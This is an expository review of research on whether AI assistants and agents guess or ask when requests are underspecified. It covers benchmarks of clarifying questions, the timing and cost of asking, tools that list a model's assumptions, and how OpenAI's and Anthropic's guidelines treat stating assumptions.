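Users often supply a missing detail a message or two later, but this may be too late to repair a wrong guess. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored 39 per cent lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces arrived in a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original wording, so the splitting itself did little harm.

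Laban and colleagues found that models from early 2025 often made assumptions in the first few messages, attempted a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily as more details arrived. If the manager's assistant behaves this way and builds a report around revenue, telling it afterwards "I meant by profit" may not undo everything that followed from the first reading. The newer agents that Li and colleagues tested also missed things users had told them, but these were mostly in the opening request, so the results don't show whether early assumptions still persist in the same way.

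*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stop asking clarifying questions at the right time. It contains 6,120 short dialogues that begin with an ambiguous request and a clarifying question. The simulated user then gives a precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong reply, or refuses to say more. At each turn, the model has to decide whether to ask or answer. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 78 per cent of the time on the first turn, 57 per cent on the second and 56 per cent on the third. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

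Luo and colleagues describe a consistent tendency to answer too early, but their figures are more mixed. Three of the ten models did better on the third turn than on the second. The third turn includes only dialogues in which the user's reply was unhelpful, so part of the change between turns comes from a different mix of users. Some models instead asked too many questions. After a precise reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 37 per cent of the time. When the user refused to say more, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted this in 14.5 per cent of cases and otherwise asked again.

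### Why models guess

The usual explanation for why models guess instead of asking is their training. Su and Cardie argue that human raters reward responses that seem helpful, so models learn to hide their doubts about what the user meant. This may well be right, but comparing finished models, as they did, can't test it. A proper test would train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare how often they ask. Luo and colleagues also blame training aimed at helpfulness and fluency, but they didn't test this either.

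These benchmarks give better evidence of how the request and the tools affect a model's behaviour. Making it clear that asking is an option has a large effect. GPT-4.1 asked about 0.3 per cent of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, but chose to ask in 78 per cent of Luo and colleagues' opening turns, where the task presented asking as one of two choices. The questions differed, so this is only a rough comparison. Tao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding a reminder to look for ambiguity and ask when necessary. All ten models with usable results asked more, but their average task accuracy rose only from 28.6 to 33.7 per cent.

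Another possible reason is that the alternative never appears in the model's context. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026), using requests such as one to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. They kept the request the same and changed what the agent's search tool returned. The table shows how often agents went ahead with the irreversible action. The three newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra.

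| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Most earlier agents could report the count when Zhao and colleagues asked about it separately, but most of those agents still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. Su and Cardie describe the same gap, but here a mistake is harder to undo. The newest models didn't show this gap. Whenever the tool's count included a second record, they opened it and never went ahead with the action. But when the tool gave no sign of a second record, they were misled as easily as the older models. In that case, the silent assumption is in effect built into the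 tool's output, and the model has no particular reason to question it.

A model may also guess because it reasons too little. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. At high effort, it rarely acted when there were two matches. However, Luo and colleagues found that models built for reasoning were not reliably better at deciding when to ask. More reasoning probably helps most when there is a record to check.

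Zhao and colleagues added a line to the prompt that limited agents to what the user's words authorised. The earlier agents then acted on 9 per cent of requests when the tool counted a second match, down from 54 per cent. But most of them also acted much less often when only one record matched, even though there was nothing to ask about.

### What constructed requests and simulated users leave out

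None of these benchmarks measures how often an assistant makes a silent assumption in ordinary use. Tao and colleagues put at least one ambiguity in every task, and Huang and colleagues made six of every seven versions incomplete. AmbigQA comes closer to ordinary use because people really typed its questions, but the questions stand alone, and "Who played Annie?" would be clear in a conversation about the 1982 film. Converting a 95 per cent guessing rate into a number of mistaken answers per week would require knowing how often real requests have important gaps.

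The gaps in benchmark prompts may also be unrealistic. Researchers delete a detail because the answer depends on it, whereas people tend to leave out what they expect the listener to work out. A model that guesses badly in a benchmark might therefore guess well for real users, or it might do worse, since users also forget things that no researcher would think to remove.

Simulated users make it harder to judge how well asking works. They usually know the complete request and reply every time, which makes asking look easier than it is. Li and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced another benchmark's simulated users with 451 people. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. But simulated users also make asking look less useful than it is by inventing requirements, as they did when GPT-6 Astra had to ask.

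Benchmark scores also tell us almost nothing about whether a person would notice the wrong reading. Li and colleagues did ask their simulated users whether the agent had done the job. The simulated users judged 56 per cent of failed action runs complete after reading the agent's reply, and 27 per cent after seeing what had changed on the website. However, some of those runs had stopped because the user wanted a draft, and language models may be more or less trusting than the people they simulate.

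Finally, marking answers right or wrong doesn't record which interpretation the model chose, so a score can't show whether its wrong guesses are all biased in the same direction.

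## Experiments with clarifying questions: what asking recovers and what it costs

To measure how much models gain from asking clarifying questions, researchers take a task with complete instructions, remove some of the details, and compare three scores. The agent works once with the complete instructions, once with the details missing, and once with the details missing but with a user available who knows them. This user is nearly always simulated.

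*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of asking on 100 tasks built from real software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. Given only the client's incomplete request, GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6 per cent of tasks. This rose to 49 per cent after it questioned a simulated client, and to 75 per cent when it had the complete requirements. Asking therefore closed 62 per cent of the gap between incomplete and complete requirements (43 of 69 points). For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figure was 52 per cent.

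Some papers instead report the score after asking as a percentage of the score with complete instructions, which can make asking look much more effective. Suppose a model scores 40 with details missing, 50 after asking and 60 with complete instructions. Its score after asking is 83 per cent of its score with complete instructions, but asking has closed only half of the gap between 40 and 60.

These experiments help show whether the assistant acts on the wrong reading, which is the first step from a silent assumption to an effect on the user. Few of them involve a real person who might notice the mistake.

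### Coding agents that have to ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. They ran six models in three settings:

- **Full**: the agent gets the original report and can't ask anything.
- **Hidden**: the agent gets a summary, which GPT-4o wrote to be too vague to work from, and can't ask anything.
- **Interaction**: the agent gets the same summary and has to question a simulated user who holds the full report.

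All six models solved more problems in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden one, with relative gains of up to 74 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its Full score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80 per cent, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54 per cent. These are shares of the Full score, although the paper at one point describes the 80 per cent as a share of the gap between the Hidden and Full scores, which would be a stronger result.

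The Interaction prompt also told the agents that the user was holding back useful details. The gain therefore shows how much the answers help an agent that has to ask. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking optional and mixed complete reports with vague ones, most models couldn't reliably tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 89 per cent accuracy when the prompt most strongly encouraged asking. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it.

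In the paper, the simulated user also knew which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60 per cent of the problems where it obtained those file locations and 38 per cent of those where it did not. It asked questions in both groups, so this does not compare asking with not asking. The model obtained the locations for only 9 per cent of problems and chose when to ask for them, so the two groups may also have differed in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller advantage when it obtained the locations (67 per cent against 61), and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with them. Asking for file locations wastes a question, because an agent can usually find the right files by searching the code.

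The models differed in how well they chose their questions. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions each, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some it could have answered by reading the code. Some of Deepseek-v2's questions were too technical for the person reporting the bug to answer.

### Which omissions matter

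It is hard to tell which missing details matter by reading the request. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each incomplete instruction in LHAW and sorted the omissions by what happened:

- **Critical**: every attempt failed.
- **Divergent**: at least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended in different results.
- **Benign**: every attempt reached the same successful result.

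The researchers discarded cases where the deletion had created a different task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which is a clear but different request. The categories depend on the agents as well as the omissions, since an omission that is critical for one agent could be benign for another that guesses better.

The table shows results on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require agents to use software tools. Each figure is the percentage of tasks the agent completed in at least one of three attempts. Pu and colleagues chose to make half of the omissions critical, so the size of the losses doesn't show how much harm omissions do in ordinary use.

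| Model | Complete instructions | One detail removed | One removed, user available | Two details removed | Two removed, user available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

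All five models did worse with two details missing than with one when they had no user to ask, but four of the five did better with two missing when they could ask. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to contribute when more is missing, which could explain a larger gain but not a higher final score. The models may have noticed a larger gap more easily. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, because each incomplete instruction came from a different original task.

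In LHAW, asking helped most with missing thresholds, filters and rules, the category that includes the manager's ranking measure. Having a user available raised success in those cases by 29 to 45 percentage points. LHAW's agents had, and used, a tool specifically for asking the user. The gain was far smaller in AM-BENCH, whose agents rarely asked about restrictions.

### More questions for the same gain

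GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both improved by 32 points on MCP-Atlas when they could ask clarifying questions. But GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its runs, usually more than once, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 per cent, usually only once. Pu and colleagues divided each model's gain by the number of questions it asked across all its runs, which gave 0.17 points per question for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

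They also had a language model review every run that contained a question. It judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38 per cent of these runs, more than any other model. The two Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little, at 27 and 31 per cent, followed by Claude at 25 per cent. The true difference is probably larger, because the review left out runs with no questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked questions in half of its runs on MCP-Atlas, a third on office tasks, and none on coding tasks.

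Whether GPT-5.2 asks too many questions also depends on the task. On the coding tasks, asking questions raised its success rate from 69 to 91 per cent, slightly higher than when it had complete instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked, and its success rate was 79 per cent, no higher than when it couldn't ask.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less per question when it asked more of them. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive who should not be disturbed, the model asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points of partial credit. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added, on average, about half as many points each as the first 124.

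### When to ask

A question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the LHAW tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked for it. On MCP-Atlas, agents that didn't know the goal succeeded in 40 per cent of cases. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78 per cent, almost as high as with complete instructions. Learning it halfway through raised success to only 44 per cent, and by 70 per cent of the way through it made no difference.

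Information about which data or files to use stayed useful for longer, because agents could do other work without it and sometimes find it themselves. But agents that received it 90 per cent of the way through succeeded 25 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for agents that never received it. A late correction can apparently disrupt finished work without leaving enough time to redo it.

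Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the halfway point of a task is worse than none, which is a broader rule than their results support. On coding tasks with a missing constraint, clarification 90 per cent of the way through raised success from 56 to 68 per cent. Some of their groups were also very small, with as few as five combinations of task and model.

They then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, and its first question came 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the manager's assistant asked as late as the first two models did, it would write about half of the customer report before asking what the report was for.

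Some gaps become visible only once the work is under way, so asking everything at the start isn't enough either. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* uses 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent typically discovers as it works. For example, a database question might ask for "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the instructions.

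All four models tested did very badly when they had to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, they succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time with complete information and 5 to 39 per cent when they had to ask for it. On the coding tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85 per cent to 1–9 per cent. But the scoring is harsh because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 13 per cent of the time. The simulated user also replies "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't match a prepared gap, whereas a helpful colleague would probably guess what the agent meant.

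Real clients and freelancers seem to settle most of these matters early. Li, Wang and colleagues examined the conversations behind their Upwork jobs. On average, 69 per cent of the requirements that emerged after the first request did so within the first quarter of the conversation's duration.

### Why people did better at finding out what a user wants

An agent can ask a question and still fail because it misunderstands the answer or can't do the work. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) isolates the step of finding out what the user wants. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the whole situation.

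Here, the assistant sees only the conversation. The user's true task is hidden and stays fixed. How much of it the user has worked out or expressed is also hidden, but can change from turn to turn. At each turn, the assistant can continue talking or commit to a task. An ideal assistant would assign a probability to each possible task, revise the probabilities after every reply, and commit once another question was no longer worth the extra turn. This extends the earlier value-of-information calculation to a whole conversation.

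In one example from Dai and colleagues, a user who wants a toy excavator for a small child starts with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the researchers showed the assistant 15 possible products in a separate conversation, so that it couldn't use the list to choose its questions, and asked it to rank them. The assistant succeeded if it had ranked the right product first when it committed to an answer. They did the same with coding and professional tasks. With the vaguest requests, the average success rate across 14 models was 22 per cent in shopping, 28 per cent in professional work and 32 per cent in coding. Picking at random would have succeeded about 7 per cent of the time.

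Fifty people each took the assistant's role in a shopping conversation, and they scored 48 per cent. Their test was easier than the main one because the conversations began with more concrete requests, and it covered only five products. On the same five products, the typical model scored about 25 per cent and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 37 per cent. The difference between people and GLM-5.1 is small enough to be due to chance, and five products are too few to represent shopping in general. Qwen3.5-35B scored 29 per cent on these five but 54 per cent in the main shopping test, even though the requests there were vaguer.

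In a follow-up test, Dai and colleagues took the conversations that people had conducted and asked the models to identify the product from them. The median score rose from about 25 to 49.5 per cent. The models could work out what the user wanted when given the right information, but they had not obtained it themselves.

Longer conversations weren't enough to identify products reliably. GPT-5.4 usually committed to an answer after one or two turns, while Qwen3.5-9B took six to eight but identified only 16 per cent of the products in the main test. Dai and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the same models might ask better questions with more reasoning.

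### Training models to ask better questions

To train a model to ask, a developer needs a way to score questions automatically. Pranav M R and colleagues, whose formula for the value of a question appeared earlier, did this by hiding information that they could later check for:

1. They took a detailed description of a photograph and split it into separate details.
2. They hid between 1 and 15 of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image.
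3. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, put questions to a simulated user who knew the whole description but answered only what it was asked.
4. The assistant wrote a final description, and another model checked which of the hidden details were in it.
5. The reward was the share of hidden details recovered. The assistant tried each request 32 times, and training reinforced what it had done in the attempts that recovered more than the average.

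When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of these details it recovered from 28 to 78 per cent. Training improved its questions but not its guesses, since without questions the trained version recovered 14 per cent and the untrained version 15 per cent.

The training was less successful at teaching the model when to stop asking. When the trained assistants could decide how many questions to ask, they usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. An assistant trained with simulated users who lost patience did slightly worse with such users than one trained with patient users.

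Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, with the plan published before they collected data. In 456 sessions, 76 people looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wanted, up to 15. Each person used both the trained and the untrained assistant without seeing the descriptions either one wrote.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
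|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in image similarity from the questions | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant produced closer matches with fewer questions and in less time, although people read and wrote more words. The last row shows the increase in a similarity score with a maximum of 1, so both gains are small. People might not notice the difference, and the experiment didn't measure whether they preferred the images. Participants could also look at exactly what they wanted throughout, unlike a manager who hasn't decided what her list is for.

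The same approach works for agents. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for each question that hit a real gap, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Their scoring combined the share of questions that hit a gap with the share of gaps the model asked about. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything, since finding four of five gaps with 50 questions earns only 14.5 out of 100. On new database tasks, training raised the model's score from 18 to 46. Training on coding tasks alone raised the database score to 30, so at least part of the skill carried over.

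### Testing whether an answer would change anything

A developer can also improve a model's questions without retraining it, by filtering out the ones that don't matter. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming. The method lists many questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups give different results on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in each group must agree on the result, so that a bug in one program doesn't look like a real difference.

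This applies the principle that a question is useless if every answer leads to the same response. If the manager had asked for a program that lists her top customers, "By revenue or by profit?" would pass the test, but a question about how the program should store the names would not.

Fang and colleagues compared the questions with a prepared list of those each task needed. Averaged over four models, 45 per cent of CONTRA's questions matched the list, and they covered 38 per cent of it. When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, 42 per cent of their questions matched, but they covered only 19 per cent of the list. An older method, which asks questions when several programs written from the same request behave differently, covered 28 per cent of the list, but only 17 per cent of its questions matched.

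Even with CONTRA, more than half of the questions weren't on the list. One reason may be that the program test doesn't account for how likely or important a difference is. A question about how to order two customers with identical revenue would pass because the programs would differ on an invented example with a tie, but the manager may never see a tie. The test also discards some good questions. With GPT-5-mini, removing it raised coverage from 35 to 39 per cent but lowered the share of matching questions from 36 to 28 per cent.

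### How many questions people will answer

There is little direct evidence on how many questions real users tolerate, but the image experiment offers some because people could stop whenever they liked. They answered a median of three questions per session out of a possible 15, and in at least a quarter of sessions they answered no more than one. They stopped sooner with the trained assistant, which asked better questions, so people may have reasons other than annoyance for stopping early. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough.

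The quality of clarifying questions seems to matter more to users than the number. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study of web search in which good questions improved people's results and poor ones hindered them. Another study they cite found that questions increased people's trust and confidence but took more mental effort. The two questions that raised satisfaction in Zheng and colleagues' own experiment were unusually good. Two researchers had rated three candidates for each decision and kept the best, and each answer came with its benefit and drawback stated.

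The participants in both experiments were paid, and each took part only once. Someone who uses an assistant at work may be less patient, and may answer the tenth question of the day less carefully than the first. An agent can reduce the delay by working on something else until the reply arrives. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) explores this possibility for agents with several tasks and one person to consult. But the questions from all those tasks still take up the same person's attention.

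### Whether asking conflicts with being helpful

The evidence suggests that making an assistant more accurate by having it ask questions makes it more tiresome mainly when the questions are poor. The trained image assistant got better results while asking people fewer questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 on MCP-Atlas with less than half as many. But asking doesn't guarantee a better result. When Li and colleagues compared runs of the same PersonaCUABench task with and without a question, four of the nine models did better when they asked and five did worse.

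Even good questions have drawbacks. The first few tend to recover the most, so an assistant that keeps asking will eventually take more of the user's time than the answers are worth. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people also checked recommendations less carefully after answering questions, so a good question can settle one assumption while making the user less likely to catch another. For the manager, one early question about how to rank her customers would probably be worth the interruption. Instead of also asking about the period, the region and the layout, the assistant might do better to state its assumptions about them in the answer.

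## Studies of stated assumptions: whether showing the choice helps

The manager's assistant could write "this year's sales, all regions, ranked by revenue" above her list instead of asking her three questions. This could keep a wrong assumption from going unnoticed and changing what she believes. The line helps only if the assistant can tell what it has assumed, and if she reads the line and corrects whatever is wrong. Three studies from 2026 examine how models identify and report their assumptions, but none observed people reading the reports.

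### Listing the assumptions in a program

Wu's AssumptionMiner, from July 2026, turns the assumptions in a program into a list that a developer can edit. Wu illustrates it with a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, the code that keeps the user logged in. The tool works in four steps:

1. A model writes the program. It then receives the request and the program together and lists every decision that the request didn't require, with at least one realistic alternative for each. The login system has five. It scrambles passwords with the outdated MD5 method, issues tokens that never expire, raises a bare error after three failed attempts, keeps sessions only in memory, and searches through its records one by one.
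2. Software links each assumption to the code it governs. It looks for words from the assumption's description, then narrows the match to the smallest relevant piece of code. The MD5 assumption leads to the function that scrambles passwords.
3. The developer reviews the assumptions on cards coloured by severity. In the example, the developer confirms four and changes MD5 to bcrypt, a stronger method.
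4. The model rewrites only the linked code, seeing five lines on either side of it. The code for sessions and failed attempts stays as it was.

Wu tested the tool on 180 short Python tasks, 150 of them from two standard sets of programming exercises. Each program contained two to five assumptions, with an average of 3.8. GPT-4o compiled the reference lists of these assumptions. Two developers checked only the lists for the other 30 tasks and accepted almost every item. More than a fifth of the assumptions concern performance, such as a choice between a fast method and a simple one, which often doesn't affect the program's results. Without these, the average would be 2.9.

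To measure how well a model finds the assumptions, Wu uses the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the model's list that is correct, and recall is the share of the reference list that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model lists four assumptions for the login system, and three of them are among the five real ones. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 score is 0.67.

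The best combination of open models scored 0.816 when an item only had to be the right kind of decision, such as one about error handling. The score fell to 0.66, about the same as in the example, when the item had to name the same decision as the reference list. The stricter score is approximate because the software that matched descriptions agreed with human judgement on only 24 of 30 sample pairs. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on the stricter test, but against reference lists it had written itself. The two open models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

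Finding assumptions in a finished program seems to be easier than anticipating them. In a preliminary trial on 30 tasks, a model scored 0.37 when it wrote the questions it would ask before coding and 0.59 when it examined the finished program. Wu's explanation is that questions asked in advance are about what might matter, while the program contains the choices the model actually made.

A false entry in the tool's list can do more damage than a missed assumption, which leaves the developer no worse off than before. In one of Wu's examples, the model listed tokens as expiring after an hour, although the code contained no expiry. A developer who believed this would have less reason to check than one who had seen no list.

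Correcting an assumption can also go wrong. AssumptionMiner's revisions changed about 24 per cent of a program's text on average, compared with 31 per cent when a model edited the whole program and 55 per cent when it rewrote the program. But 17 per cent of AssumptionMiner's revised programs did not compile, usually because one assumption depended on another, while all the programs from the other methods compiled. After the switch to bcrypt, for example, the code for rejecting a bad password could still rely on the old method. Wu checked only whether the revised programs compiled, so some that compiled may not have done what the developer wanted.

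The manager could have the same problem. Re-sorting a list by profit is easy, but a finished report may also contain charts and recommendations based on the revenue ranking.

### What people leave out of research questions

A useful note has to cover the details that people actually omit. Wen and colleagues collected real examples for UNDERSPEC-DR, the October 2026 test used in their study of deep research agents. The examples came from three junior researchers who used an agent called DR Tulu in their own work for two weeks. When a report didn't meet their needs, they rewrote the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied.

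Wen and colleagues compared the first and final versions of 203 questions. In 176 pairs, the final version contained information that the first had lacked:

- 45 per cent of these pairs added a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population.
- 37 per cent added a precise technical term.
- 33 per cent added a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to use in a comparison.

Some pairs added more than one kind. The manager's missing ranking measure would count as a preference. The researchers shared only the conversations where the first answer disappointed them, so the figures describe what was missing from unsuccessful questions and can't show how often people ask incomplete ones.

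Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave the questions to three agents. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, removing all of it cut the agents' coverage of what the full question called for by 60 to 65 per cent. This loss was even larger than on the two benchmarks described earlier, where citations stayed about as accurate. Removing the scope or blurring a technical term usually did more harm than removing a preference.

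### Why open assumptions went with worse answers

The table shows how the agents responded when all the key details were missing. Each range gives the percentage of runs across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
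| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

The two smaller agents, trained specifically for this kind of research, almost never asked questions. All three agents stated assumptions most often on DeepResearch Bench. DR Tulu stated them in 51 per cent of its runs there and in about 13 per cent on each of the other two benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues also compared how much quality the agents lost when they stated an assumption with how much they lost when they showed no sign of noticing the gap. The runs with stated assumptions lost more in three of the four conditions (missing scope, vague terms, missing preferences, or all three together).

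This result doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook a gap when the intended meaning is easy to guess, and notice it when the request is really unclear. That could produce their result even if stating an assumption has no effect on the score. Suppose 100 questions have mild gaps that lose 5 points each, and 100 have severe gaps that lose 30. If the agent states assumptions for 10 of the mild cases and 50 of the severe ones, those 60 answers lose an average of 25.8 points, while the other 140 lose an average of 13.9. A fair test would be to give an agent the same questions twice, once with an instruction to state its assumptions and once without.

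The scoring also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that users can easily spot a mistake and correct it. One question asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name with "a fungus", DR Tulu said that it would interpret the nets in two related systems, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A biologist who read that line would know to name the species and try again, but the score covers only the first report.

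However, redoing a deep research report means repeating the whole search. An agent could avoid much of that waste by stating its assumptions before it starts, while the user can still stop it.

### Notes on right and wrong answers alike

If an assistant attaches a note to nearly every answer, a note does little to show which answers are wrong. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (November 2026), the engineering-design study mentioned earlier, included a version of its test in which the agent could not ask questions and had to assume whatever was missing. The agent produced 41 correct specifications and 6 wrong ones. For each of three possible warning signs, the table shows how many of the correct and wrong specifications had it.

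| Warning sign | 6 wrong specifications | 41 correct specifications |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mentioned an assumption in its closing message | 6 | 41 |
| The agent mentioned an assumption in the specification's notes | 5 | 19 |
| Software found a number it couldn't trace to the brief | 3 | 1 |

The closing messages were useless as a warning because the agent mentioned an assumption in every one, even though the researchers classified 40 of the 47 briefs as containing everything it needed. The notes inside the specifications were slightly more informative. Of the 24 specifications with a note, 21 per cent were wrong, compared with 4 per cent of the 23 without one. With only six errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

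In another version, the agent tagged each value as either stated in the brief or assumed. This didn't solve the problem, because the agent marked assumptions in all eight of its wrong specifications but also in most of the correct ones.

These results show that the notes are a poor warning of errors, but an engineer can also use them to decide what to check. An agent that fills a gap correctly has still made an assumption, so a note on a correct specification isn't a false alarm for this purpose. For example, an engineer who knows the real direction of a load can tell whether a note that it points downwards is right. The researchers tested only whether a note was present, and no engineers took part.

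Reading the notes still takes time, since an engineer would have to read 24 of them to catch at most five errors. The researchers estimate that someone with a written brief would need only 25 seconds of clicking, typing and thinking to set up and release a design through the agent. That estimate excludes the time to compare the specification with the brief.

The check in the third row of the table suggests a way to make notes more selective. Software checks each number that sets a position or a force, and flags any that it can't derive from the brief by simple arithmetic. It doesn't use the agent's reports about itself. Across all the main conditions and both AI providers tested, the check flagged 12 of 32 wrong specifications and 11 of 332 correct ones. It missed errors in which the agent misused the brief's own numbers, such as by applying a load in the wrong direction. The researchers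 devised the check after the main runs, so it needs testing on new briefs.

For the manager, a similar check would flag "ranked by revenue" because the word "revenue" isn't in her request. It would not flag the phrase if she had asked for her top customers by revenue.

The notes also need to separate important assumptions from trivial ones. One of the six wrong specifications would have made the part about 2.6 times as flexible under the intended load. Elsewhere, the researchers accepted small differences in a pad's thickness because the brief had left the thickness open. The severity colours on Wu's cards could help developers find the choices that matter, although Wu did not test whether the ratings were accurate.

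### Whether people read the notes and act on them

The case for stating assumptions depends heavily on how many errors the note helps people catch. The earlier calculation used invented figures, with a note raising the manager's catch rate from 20 to 80 per cent, and none of these three studies provides real figures to replace them.

Suppose the note raises her catch rate to only 40 per cent. Stating the assumption is then worth 6.94 points before subtracting the time it takes to read, compared with 8.38 in the original example and 6.22 for saying nothing. A question is now worth asking if it loses her less than 3.06 points, up from 1.62. Whether an assistant should ask or state its assumption could therefore depend on how much a note raises the catch rate, which nobody has measured in these settings.

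A note may not always work. Even if the manager reads "ranked by revenue", she may think it only describes the list. A note that adds "by profit, the order reverses" gives her more reason to stop and think. Experiments described later also found that warning people about biased AI suggestions did not reliably protect them, though a general warning is less useful than a note that names the choice and its alternative.

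Researchers could settle much of this by giving people answers based on a wrong reading, showing the note to a random half of them, and counting how many in each half notice the mistake. They could also vary the note's wording and whether it comes before or after the answer. A second wrong assumption that the note doesn't mention would be worth including. Zheng and colleagues found that people reviewed recommendations less carefully after answering clarifying questions, and a note might similarly make people trust everything it leaves out.

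Wu leaves the effect on developers' decisions to future user studies, and the engineering researchers also list a study with participants as a next step.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to make at least some of these choices visible. When OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in early 2025, it said it wanted models to understand the user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details". It presented this as part of helping people make their own decisions.

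Two of the five core values in the current version of the Model Spec, from October 2026, bear on silent assumptions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This seems to favour telling the manager that the assistant ranked by revenue, since the ranking is something the model did. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the manager can hardly choose between rankings if she doesn't know that the assistant has already chosen one.

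These values don't determine when a note is worth including. Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to standards the user hasn't stated. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. Reversibility matters because an assumption the user can see can still be hard to change, as the broken programs in Wu's test showed.

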